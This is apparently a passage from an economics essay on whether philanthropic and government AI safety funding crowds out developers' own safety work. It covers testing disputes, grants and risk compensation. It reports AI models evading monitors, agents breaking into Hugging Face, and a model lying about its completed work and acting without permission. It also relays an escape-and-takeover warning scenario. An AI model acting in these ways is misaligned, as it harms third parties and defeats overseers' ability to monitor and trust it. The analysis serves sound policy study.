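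Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. In one example with three specialists, a weak floor made two of the three products less safe.

The best results come from floors on both companies. In the last row of the table, safety is twice as high as without any rule, and both companies earn more. Each would willingly promise 0.5 if it could trust the other to do the same, but the specialist moves last and would break its promise. This may be another reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

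As with the rule on American school grants, a government would struggle to tell whether its floor was weak, because it can't observe what would have happened without the floor. It could avoid this problem by setting a floor for the developer too. In the example, requiring the developer alone to reach 0.35 would raise the final level to 0.6, because the specialist would still add its usual 0.25.

Governments that test frontier models examine the developer's own model, which is where this theory suggests looking. But as long as the tests are voluntary, they set no minimum safety standard. The theory is also about ordinary product safety, which customers pay for and a specialist company can improve. A medical chatbot company can add a warning about drug doses, but it can't do much about a frontier model that tries to escape from its developer's computers.

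### When one government's tests displace another's

In September 2026 the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw them. An official said that the developers were "American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

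Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of tests before a release, according to Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The American request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

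The Americans asked the British only to wait, but a test that starts after a model's release can't help the developer decide whether to release it. Replacing British tests with CAISI's would also have meant much less testing, judging by the two bodies' budgets. The National Security Agency has far more money than either, though nobody outside the government knows how much of it goes to testing AI.

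The dispute lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the American government had withdrawn its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't be sure any arrangement will last. By December the institute had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it did not say whether it had tested the model before release.

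The weeks-long dispute came close to a natural experiment on crowding out, because diplomacy reduced outside testing for some models and not others. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release but apparently not Mythos 5.1. If developers had been relying on the institute, we would expect them to have run more of their own tests on the models it couldn't test. Nobody has published a comparison of developers' own testing across the two groups of models, and one would be hard to interpret. American officials may have tested the models the institute couldn't, and a developer that expected the dispute to end soon had little reason to hire more testers.

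### Did Britain's biosecurity lab attract company money?

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect new diseases early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government has promised £100 million (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). OpenAI will add £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support.

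Developers contributed £200 million alongside £100 million from the government, but none of the developers' share is cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The crowd-out rate would be −2 if that share were taken at face value, meaning that each pound from the government attracted £2 from developers.

A credit costs a company less than its face value if the company has computers to spare. Suppose it costs 40 pence in electricity and equipment to provide £1 of credits. If the lab used all £200 million, the companies would spend £80 million. If it used only half, they would spend £40 million, and the rate would be −0.4. The cost is higher when computing power is scarce. A company with no spare capacity has to turn away a paying customer to serve the lab, so each £1 of credits costs it up to £1 in lost sales. (The 40 pence is invented,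 since neither company has published its costs.)

We also don't know how much of this the companies would have given anyway. OpenAI will provide access to its most capable relevant models through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme, and British researchers might have benefited from that without the lab. The companies also get something in return, since scientists who learn to work with their models may later persuade their employers to buy them.

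The lab's first projects reduce the harm that a biological attack would do, whether or not the attacker had used AI. They won't make any AI model safer, so the companies' contributions aren't precaution in the usual sense. Anthropic's technical support could even reduce its other safety work if the people providing that support would otherwise be testing its models for biological risks. The credits would do so only if the company's own safety researchers were short of computing power.

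## Does philanthropic alignment funding replace research that developers would have paid for?

Philanthropists now give AI safety several times what they gave two years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Nobody has measured how much of this money pays for research that developers would otherwise have done. The best available guide is whether a company could profit from the research, which varies a great deal by topic.

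### The grants

Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million in July 2026. Of that, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Other recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

Coefficient Giving decides quickly. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman waited 12 days for $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Quick decisions make sense in a field that changes every month, but they leave a funder little time to find out whether a developer is already planning the same research.

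The British government's Alignment Project is much smaller. It started with just over £15 million, and by early 2026 new partners had raised its funding to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Many of the chosen projects are in subjects far from a chatbot company's daily work. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

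### Why did OpenAI give money to outsiders?

OpenAI, one of the new partners, gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them.

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift counts as its own safety effort because OpenAI paid for it. The gift is crowding in if the other partners' £21.4 million led OpenAI to spend more on safety than it otherwise would have. If OpenAI would have spent none of the gift money on safety without them, the crowd-out rate is −5.6/21.4, or about −0.26. The rate is zero if OpenAI would have given the same sum to other outside researchers, or if the money came out of the budget of its own alignment researchers. In the second case, the gift replaced internal work but did not change OpenAI's total safety spending.

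OpenAI had already launched a $10 million grant programme for outside alignment researchers in December 2023, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. That makes it more likely that the £5.6 million would have gone to some outside researchers anyway.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company concentrates on research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and wants outsiders to explore theories that might matter if today's methods stop working. OpenAI had no say in which projects the institute chose. We would expect this arrangement if OpenAI was paying for work it didn't intend to do itself, but a company replacing its own theorists with cheaper outside ones could have published much the same announcement.

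OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, but this is weak evidence of replacement. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's job was to promote the company's mission, and that its seven members all moved to other teams. The gift was a small donation of a kind that OpenAI had made before, so it was probably neither crowding in nor a substitute for internal research.

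Developers can also get something back from such gifts. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its product for training models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests projects on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the company had just released two. The grants may well produce useful research, and they also help the company find out how safe its own models are.

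### What would companies have paid for?

The September 2026 essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* concludes from its model of commercial incentives that outside work has roughly zero impact if a company would have found that work profitable to do itself.

Suppose a company can earn $1.20 from each extra dollar it spends on making its models more capable. It has four possible safety projects, each costing $10 million:

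| Project | Return on each dollar |
|---|---|
| Blocking jailbreaks | $2.00 |
| Reducing false statements | $1.50 |
| Monitoring AI agents | $1.30 |
| Studying how groups of agents behave | $0.90 |

The company spends $30 million on the first three projects. If a foundation then pays a university to do the monitoring project, the company saves $10 million. The only safety project left would return 90 cents per dollar spent, so the company puts the $10 million into capabilities, and the crowd-out rate is 1. If the foundation had paid for the study of groups of agents instead, the rate would have been 0.

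This result depends on how the company sets its budget. If its executives give the safety team $30 million a year and let the team choose the projects, the team will spend the saved $10 million on the fourth project. The university then displaces the company's monitoring work but doesn't reduce the company's total safety effort. The same thing happens if the university's results make the fourth project easier, so that it now earns $1.25.

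Companies don't publish enough to show which kind of budget they use. Computing power, at least, is easy to move between uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development and customers, and notes that demand has usually exceeded supply. Other teams at Anthropic would therefore want any chips its safety researchers didn't need.

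How much harm this does depends on how the lab uses the freed compute. Suppose outside research lets a lab in Gan's model move a fifth of its safety compute, or 1% of its total compute, to capability research. By the model's formulas, the lab would finish its 18-month race about three days sooner. If it used that compute to serve customers instead, its capabilities would arrive no sooner.

The essay also describes this side effect as minor because companies' safety budgets are small. It adds that published research can save money for every company that uses it, and that saving a company money is good if you believe the company will use the money to benefit humanity.

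Another reason to doubt that similar work has zero impact is that two teams with the same budget and topic can produce different research. One concern in the essay is that people who care only about measurable results will hide a model's bad behaviour, leaving a model that deceives. A university team without a product to launch might look for the cause instead. Even if the company then cancelled a project of equal cost, it could still end up with a safer model.

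### The topics that companies neglected

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to identify safety research that companies had little reason to fund. They sorted by topic the 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, then considered the commercial incentives for each topic. The last column below gives more recent counts from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by all kinds of authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The two studies used different categories, so I matched the closest ones.

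| Topic | Company papers, 2022–24 | Commercial incentive, as judged in 2024 | Conference papers, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes chatbots more helpful | 621 |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: may help in designing better models | 657 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses | 298 |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: slow and speculative | 27 |
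| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Weak: could alarm the public and create legal liability | 5 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Weak: hard to say who is to blame for a failure | 45 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Unclear, but likely to grow if outsiders showed promise | 9 |

Delaney and colleagues expected safety by design, model organisms and the safety of interacting systems to progress slowly without outside money. A funder worried about crowding out would have funded these topics first. But a topic may also have few papers because it is unpromising or because companies don't publish their work on it. Conference papers also leave out much of the field, because many safety researchers publish only online.

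Some parts of popular research topics are still neglected. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on human feedback methods that were ready to use and to neglect speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-invented debate. Resolution's theoretical work therefore seems unlikely to displace much company research. Its experiments are more likely to do so, since companies run many alignment experiments themselves.

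Research on AI control shows how outsiders can create demand for a topic. Researchers at Redwood did much of the early work, when the three companies had published nothing in that category. Redwood could hardly have crowded out the companies' own work on control, because there was barely any. OpenAI now uses a significant amount of compute to monitor its agents, which is a form of control. The Hugging Face break-in was the immediate reason, so we can't say how much of this monitoring OpenAI would have done without Redwood's research.

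Developers' incentives can also change during a grant. In 2024 companies had little reason to study interacting AI systems, but they had obvious reasons after OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. A three-year grant on this topic that started in 2025 might have displaced almost no company research in its first year and a good deal in its last.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader idea of safety and found other gaps. It compared five AI companies with six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with risks such as misinformation, or with uses such as medicine and finance. The companies published about 8 papers on misinformation, against 53 from the universities. Only 6% of the universities' papers covered these risks or uses, so a lack of commercial incentive can't be the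 whole explanation. Outsiders also lack data on how people use the companies' products, so a grant for this research may achieve little unless a company cooperates.

Philanthropic funding may replace other outside money as well as company money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is acknowledged in 120 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be checked, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. The researchers behind the rest had mostly found support elsewhere. A grant to one of them might free university money for other uses without affecting any AI company.

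### Two $10 million grants

Suppose a foundation can give $10 million either for defences against jailbreaks or for mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe. It guesses that the crowd-out rate is 0.8 for the defences, which companies need for their products, and 0.1 for the proofs.

| | Jailbreak defences | Proofs of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cut in developers' own safety spending | $8 million | $1 million |
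| Safety work added | $2 million | $9 million |
| Cost of each added dollar | $5.00 | $1.11 |

The grant for proofs adds 4.5 times as much safety work as the grant for jailbreak defences, but it is still the worse choice if a dollar spent on defences does more than 4.5 times as much good, which it might. For example, if jailbreak research has a 50% chance of producing something useful, proofs have a 10% chance, and success is equally valuable in either case, the grant for defences adds an expected $1 million of successful research (2 × 0.5) and the grant for proofs adds $0.9 million (9 × 0.1).

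The order can reverse again if developers move the money they save from safety to capabilities. If each dollar moved does 2 cents' worth of harm, the defences fall by 0.16 to 0.84 and the proofs fall by 0.02 to 0.88.

A choice this close depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the true crowd-out rates were 0.6 and 0.3, the grants would add $4 million and $7 million, and funding the proofs would clearly be the worse choice. A low crowd-out rate makes a neglected topic worth considering, but it is a poor reason to fund research that probably won't work.

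### Does preventing failures weaken the demand for safety?

The second half of *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that safety effort works like a thermostat. When an AI system fails in public, companies and governments become more worried and do more about safety. Failures then become rarer, the worry fades and the effort falls again. If this is right, a foundation could pay for work that no company would have done and still achieve little, because fewer failures would lead companies to do less other safety work.

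The effect of philanthropic funding depends on how a company decides how much safety work to pay for. Suppose a company would have 12 serious incidents a year without any safety teams, and each team prevents one. If the company keeps hiring until it is down to four incidents, it hires eight teams. When a foundation pays for three more teams outside the company, the company needs only five of its own. There are still four incidents a year, and the crowd-out rate is 1 because each outside team has replaced one of the company's.

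The company might instead hire one team for each incident it sees. It would then have six teams and six incidents. With three outside teams, it would have 4.5 teams of its own and 4.5 incidents. It would have cut 1.5 teams in response to three, so the crowding-out rate is 0.5 and the public is safer. Full crowding out requires a company that targets a fixed number of incidents and adjusts its hiring until it reaches that number.

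The break-in led OpenAI to put more effort into safety, at least for a while, though smaller warnings in the preceding weeks had not. OpenAI's response to the break-in was also mixed. In August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OpenAI may have lost no staff or expertise by doing this, but the change is hard to read as a sign of greater effort.

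The essay says that OpenAI's effort had fallen behind what its more capable models required, which made the break-in more likely. That could be true, but the break-in is weak evidence for it, because a year without incidents would also have fit the theory, as a sign that effort was about right. Governments can also fail to act on enormous warnings. The essay suggests that the world would be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had been lobbying for it before Covid-19, which would mean that a disaster that killed millions was not enough by itself to bring about that preparation.

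A thermostat of this kind responds to failures people can see. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being observed produces no warnings, so companies may feel safe when they aren't. The essay argues that the cycle stops working once AI systems can take over the world, since the next failure could be the last. It therefore favors large warnings that come early, while people can still contain them. It even suggests that companies shouldn't use control techniques yet, because these might hide problems that would otherwise alarm governments.

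Most people will object to this, with good reason. An AI system that breaks into other companies' computers harms people who never agreed to be part of a lesson for governments. A company that knows how to prevent such a break-in has a duty to do so, however the news might affect politicians. A foundation is in a different position because it has to turn down most proposals anyway, so choosing research on a treaty over research on monitoring isn't the same as switching off a safeguard.

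The plan is also dangerous even if one accepts its premises. The essay's example of a useful warning is an AI system that copies itself out of the company, hacks data centres and steals cryptocurrency before someone contains it, but nobody can guarantee that it would be contained. The essay says that when AI systems will be able to take over is unknown and could be soon. It also says that small failures may lead companies to do the work that prevents large ones, which makes it hard to know how any one safeguard affects the chance of a large warning.

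There are safer ways to alarm people. Testers can show an AI system attacking computers in a simulation, as the British institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Resolution hopes to make progress on alignment or find evidence of why it is hard. A convincing demonstration that current methods can't work would also warn people without hurting anyone.

The essay does not object to ambitious research like Resolution's, which is unlikely to prevent the failures of today's models, but it favors funding political advocacy and ways of verifying treaties. Advocacy funding could also be offset, because AI companies may respond by spending more on lobbying against it. The essay expresses the hope that the companies would have to spend far more than the advocates, since the public distrusts the companies.

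### Competing for researchers

Funders need safety researchers to hire, and there aren't many. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. If there were 300, an institute that hired 30 of them would take a tenth of the field.

Coefficient Giving wants some of these people to leave AI companies. It thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. Resolution can't match the shares that frontier developers offer their staff, but part of its grant depends on successful hiring, so it has a reason to hire fast.

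When a safety researcher leaves Anthropic to start a safety nonprofit, the effect on the total number of safety researchers depends on who replaces them. If Anthropic moves one of its capabilities researchers into the job, there is one more safety researcher and one fewer capabilities researcher. If Anthropic hires from a university safety group, or can't find anyone suitable, the total stays the same. The researcher who left may achieve more or less in the new job, because they lose access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute but gain the freedom to work on problems that don't help a product.

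Outside grants can also draw people away from government institutes and universities. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, but he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before he led Resolution. Hiring from these institutions doesn't reduce any developer's safety effort, but it means that total outside effort grows by less than the amount of work the grant funds.

Rival companies probably compete harder for safety staff than charities do. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, moved to Thinking Machines in February 2025. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, joined the same startup, and none of these moves required foundation funding.

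Training new people eases the shortage. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led more safety papers in the conference study than any other organisation tracked. Some of its mentors work at AI companies and many of its graduates take jobs there, so philanthropists pay part of the companies' training costs.

Suppose a programme trains 20 people, of whom eight join nonprofits and 12 join AI companies. Five of the 12 take jobs that the companies created because good candidates had become easier to find, and the other seven take jobs that someone else would have filled. If the seven people they displaced end up outside AI safety, the programme has added 13 safety researchers, eight at nonprofits and five at companies. The five extra company researchers are crowding in, even though the companies have saved some money on recruitment. If companies had a fixed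 number of safety jobs, the programme would add only the eight at nonprofits.

### When AI wealth pays for outside safety work

Some future philanthropic money will come from the AI companies themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would give at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make 5% worth about $75 billion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

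Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and can be revoked (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value rises and falls with the share price. Donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, lists "AI Resilience" as one of three initial programmes, alongside life sciences.

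Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If even 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Anthropic's founders have a reason not to let the company leave safety research to their charities. Their pledge implies that they own about 9% of the company, since $112 billion is 80% of $140 billion. If Anthropic spends an extra $100 million on safety research that brings in no revenue, the founders bear about $9 million of the cost and the other shareholders bear the rest. If the founders donate the money instead, they bear the whole cost, apart from any tax relief. The other shareholders would rather the founders paid, and there are many more of these shareholders now that the company is public.

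Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if AI wealth comes to pay for most groups like Redwood, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices. A crash would then reduce developers' own safety budgets and outside funding at the same time. Work that a developer had dropped because outsiders were doing it might stop altogether.

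Donors may also avoid grants that could cost them money. Someone with $1 billion in Anthropic shares loses $10 million if the price falls by 1%, which could easily happen if a nonprofit persuaded the government to delay the company's next model. Such a donor might fund interpretability research but not a campaign to pause AI development. That would push philanthropic money towards research that developers find useful, where crowding out is most likely. Donors could remove this conflict of interest by selling their shares before choosing grants.

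### Paying for a seat on OpenAI's board

Philanthropists have also funded a developer directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years. A developer can easily absorb a grant like this into its general budget. If OpenAI had spent a tenth of any extra money on safety, the grant would have added $3 million to safety work and $27 million to everything else, including making AI more capable.

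Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the chance to influence how the company handled safety, not from the money. The grant gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, and he later defended the decision on those grounds. Critics replied that the grant had helped to speed up the AI race and had made OpenAI look more respectable to people worried about AI, some of whom went to work there.

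The crowd-out rate of the $30 million matters little, because a board member who persuaded OpenAI to spend 1% more of its budget on safety would eventually have added far more than that. But a funder can lose this influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year but lost her seat after voting in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who was soon reinstated.

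## Can outside safety work make developers bolder without cutting their safety budgets?

A developer that takes more risks because outside safety work has reduced the danger can undo the benefit of that work without cutting its safety staff. This would not show up in a study of safety budgets. Economists have measured this effect, called risk compensation, among drivers. Nobody has measured it at AI companies, although in 2026 OpenAI held models back for safety reasons and released them once it had better safeguards.

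### Safer cars and faster drivers

The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the late 1960s the American government began to require seat belts, collapsible steering columns and other safety equipment in new cars. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the rules, and found that about the same number died with them. People inside the cars were more likely to survive a crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died. He concluded that drivers had offset the whole benefit by driving less carefully.

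Most later researchers found a much smaller effect. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some signs of riskier driving, but the protection from the new equipment far outweighed it. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American states that had made seat belts compulsory. If belted drivers had become reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase, and the laws reduced deaths overall.

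The evidence for risk compensation is stronger in motor racing. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) studied a 2001 rule that made NASCAR drivers wear a head and neck protection device. Accidents became more common, although serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

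We should expect more compensation where people have a lot to gain from taking risks and only the danger holds them back. For example, a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win the race, while a commuter who does the same only gets home a minute earlier. AI developers have a lot to gain, but it is harder to say whether danger is what holds them back.

### How more safety work can mean less safety

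A simple model that has circulated among AI safety researchers shows how far risk compensation could go. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S. The developer does none of its own, so there is nothing to crowd out. It sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely people use it. The chance that the world survives is

exp(−C/S)

With C at zero there is no risk. More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it. The developer gets C + k if the world survives and 0 if it doesn't, so it makes

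exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

as large as possible. The number k is how much better the developer considers life without advanced AI than a catastrophe. If k is zero, it thinks the two are equally bad.

One more unit of capability is worth having only if the world survives, so its expected benefit is exp(−C/S). It also reduces the chance of survival by exp(−C/S)/S, and the developer then stands to lose everything it has, C + k. It stops adding capability when the benefit equals the cost:

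exp(−C/S) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)/S

The exponentials cancel, which leaves

C = S − k

If S is less than k, the developer chooses zero capability. Above that point, it adds one unit of capability for each unit of outside safety work. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work, S | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
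|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When S rises from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept its AI's capability the same. Instead, the developer triples capability, and the chance of survival falls to 0.47. This choice is rational for the developer. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because the much bigger prize outweighs the somewhat smaller chance of winning it.

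In this model, doubling safety work (S) lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk. A developer with k = 0 doubles its capability, so its chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, the developer starts out more cautious, but extra safety work reduces that caution. Safety work therefore lowers the chance of survival for the developers that dislike catastrophe most, though they remain safer than the others at any given S. It raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would rather have a catastrophe than no AI.

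The limit on capability changes the result because a developer that has reached it can't get any bolder, so further safety work raises the chance of survival. The chance of survival therefore follows a U shape, falling while safety work is making a dangerous technology usable and recovering once people are using the technology about as much as they want to.

Aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led many more people to fly, and some of them died. Airlines today would gain little from flying recklessly, so making aircraft safer now mostly reduces deaths.

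The model leaves out delay. A developer needs time to learn of a new safety method, trust it and build something more ambitious, and until then the method reduces risk with nothing to offset it. The delay also means that a researcher who sees no change at the companies a month after publishing can't conclude that there will be none.

### Do developers hold back enough for this to matter?

When this model appeared, the main objection was that AI developers weren't holding much back. A developer already going as fast as it can, like the one in the lower rows of the table, can't speed up when outside work makes its AI safer. The reply was that developers may stop well short of what they could build once AI systems offer enormous rewards along with a serious chance of disaster. Outside safety work could then lead them to go further.

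In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, at least for a few weeks, because Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability before. On August 18 many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first.

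OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. By then the company had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly released and lists the protections it had added, including stricter isolation, monitoring and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

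Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model seemed less likely to misbehave in the first place.

OpenAI's rules are meant to set an acceptable level of risk and let capability rise as far as safeguards allow. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI doesn't release a highly capable model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model at the critical capability level must also meet this condition during development. Better safeguards, whether they come from OpenAI or a university, therefore let OpenAI release more capable models sooner.

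Such a rule could still be a great improvement. Suppose the developer in the model had to keep the chance of survival at 0.9 or above. With S at 4, it could choose a capability of at most 0.42, instead of the 3 it would otherwise choose. If outsiders doubled S, it could double capability and keep survival at 0.9. The developer would then use all the added safety to raise capability, but at a far lower risk than it would have chosen without the rule. The danger is that it overestimates its safeguards and believes the chance of survival is 0.9 when it is actually lower.

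### The model that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October and was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

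The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, because OpenAI gave up a finished and more capable product. If safety concerns can keep such a model off the market, a method that resolves them can lead to its release. If an outside team had published a good fix for this kind of deception in August, OpenAI might well have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

It is less clear how much restraint OpenAI needed to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about whether it has done its work, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release it. It had other models to sell too, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI said it would work on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. By December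 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had given up one model for only a short time.

Anthropic used its safeguards as a reason not to slow down. In August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the measures in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is close to the model's prediction that a developer that trusts its safeguards goes further than it would without them. But the safeguards were largely Anthropic's own, and they may have been good enough to justify its confidence. Axios also notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

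The objection is weaker now that developers hold back some of what they have built, usually for weeks. It still has some force, because none of the 2026 cases shows an outsider's work leading a developer to release something it would otherwise have withheld. The closest thing to an example is the earlier development of training on human feedback. It made chatbots more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but nobody has tested whether it had that second effect.

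### Which safety work makes developers bolder?

Safety work is most likely to increase risk when it makes a very dangerous system just safe enough for a developer to choose to release it. Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Without a catastrophe, the modest model is worth 2 to the developer and the powerful one is worth 4. The modest model has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the powerful one has only a 40% chance. A catastrophe is worth 0 in either case, so the expected values are 1.8 and 1.6, and the developer releases the modest model.

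An outside team then improves the powerful model's chance from 40% to 50%. Its expected value is now 2, so the developer switches to it, and the world's chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 90% to 50%. If the team had instead improved the modest model from 90% to 95%, the developer would have kept it and everyone would have been safer. Raising the powerful model to 95% would have been just as safe and given the developer a better product, so the harm comes from improving that model only partway.

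This favours work on systems that companies are about to release anyway, but companies are also most likely to pay for that work themselves. Research on more dangerous systems displaces less of their own safety spending but could tempt them to take more risk. A funder can't fully avoid both problems by choosing the right topic.

Developers may also overestimate outside safety work. In the model with k = 1, suppose outsiders publish a method that seems to raise S from 2 to 4 but has no effect. The developer increases capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. Something like this could happen if a technique removed the small, common failures that people notice but left a rare, disastrous one. If developers instead underestimate a method, they take less extra risk than it would justify, and more of the benefit goes to safety.

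A limit on capability that doesn't depend on safety work would stop developers from responding to added safety by building more capable AI. If a treaty held capability at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would lift survival to 0.78. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also for continuing to build smarter AI. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* explains, these limits would move as confidence in safety grew. They would therefore slow developers but not stop them from turning later safety work into capability.

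### Cheaper computing power for competing developers

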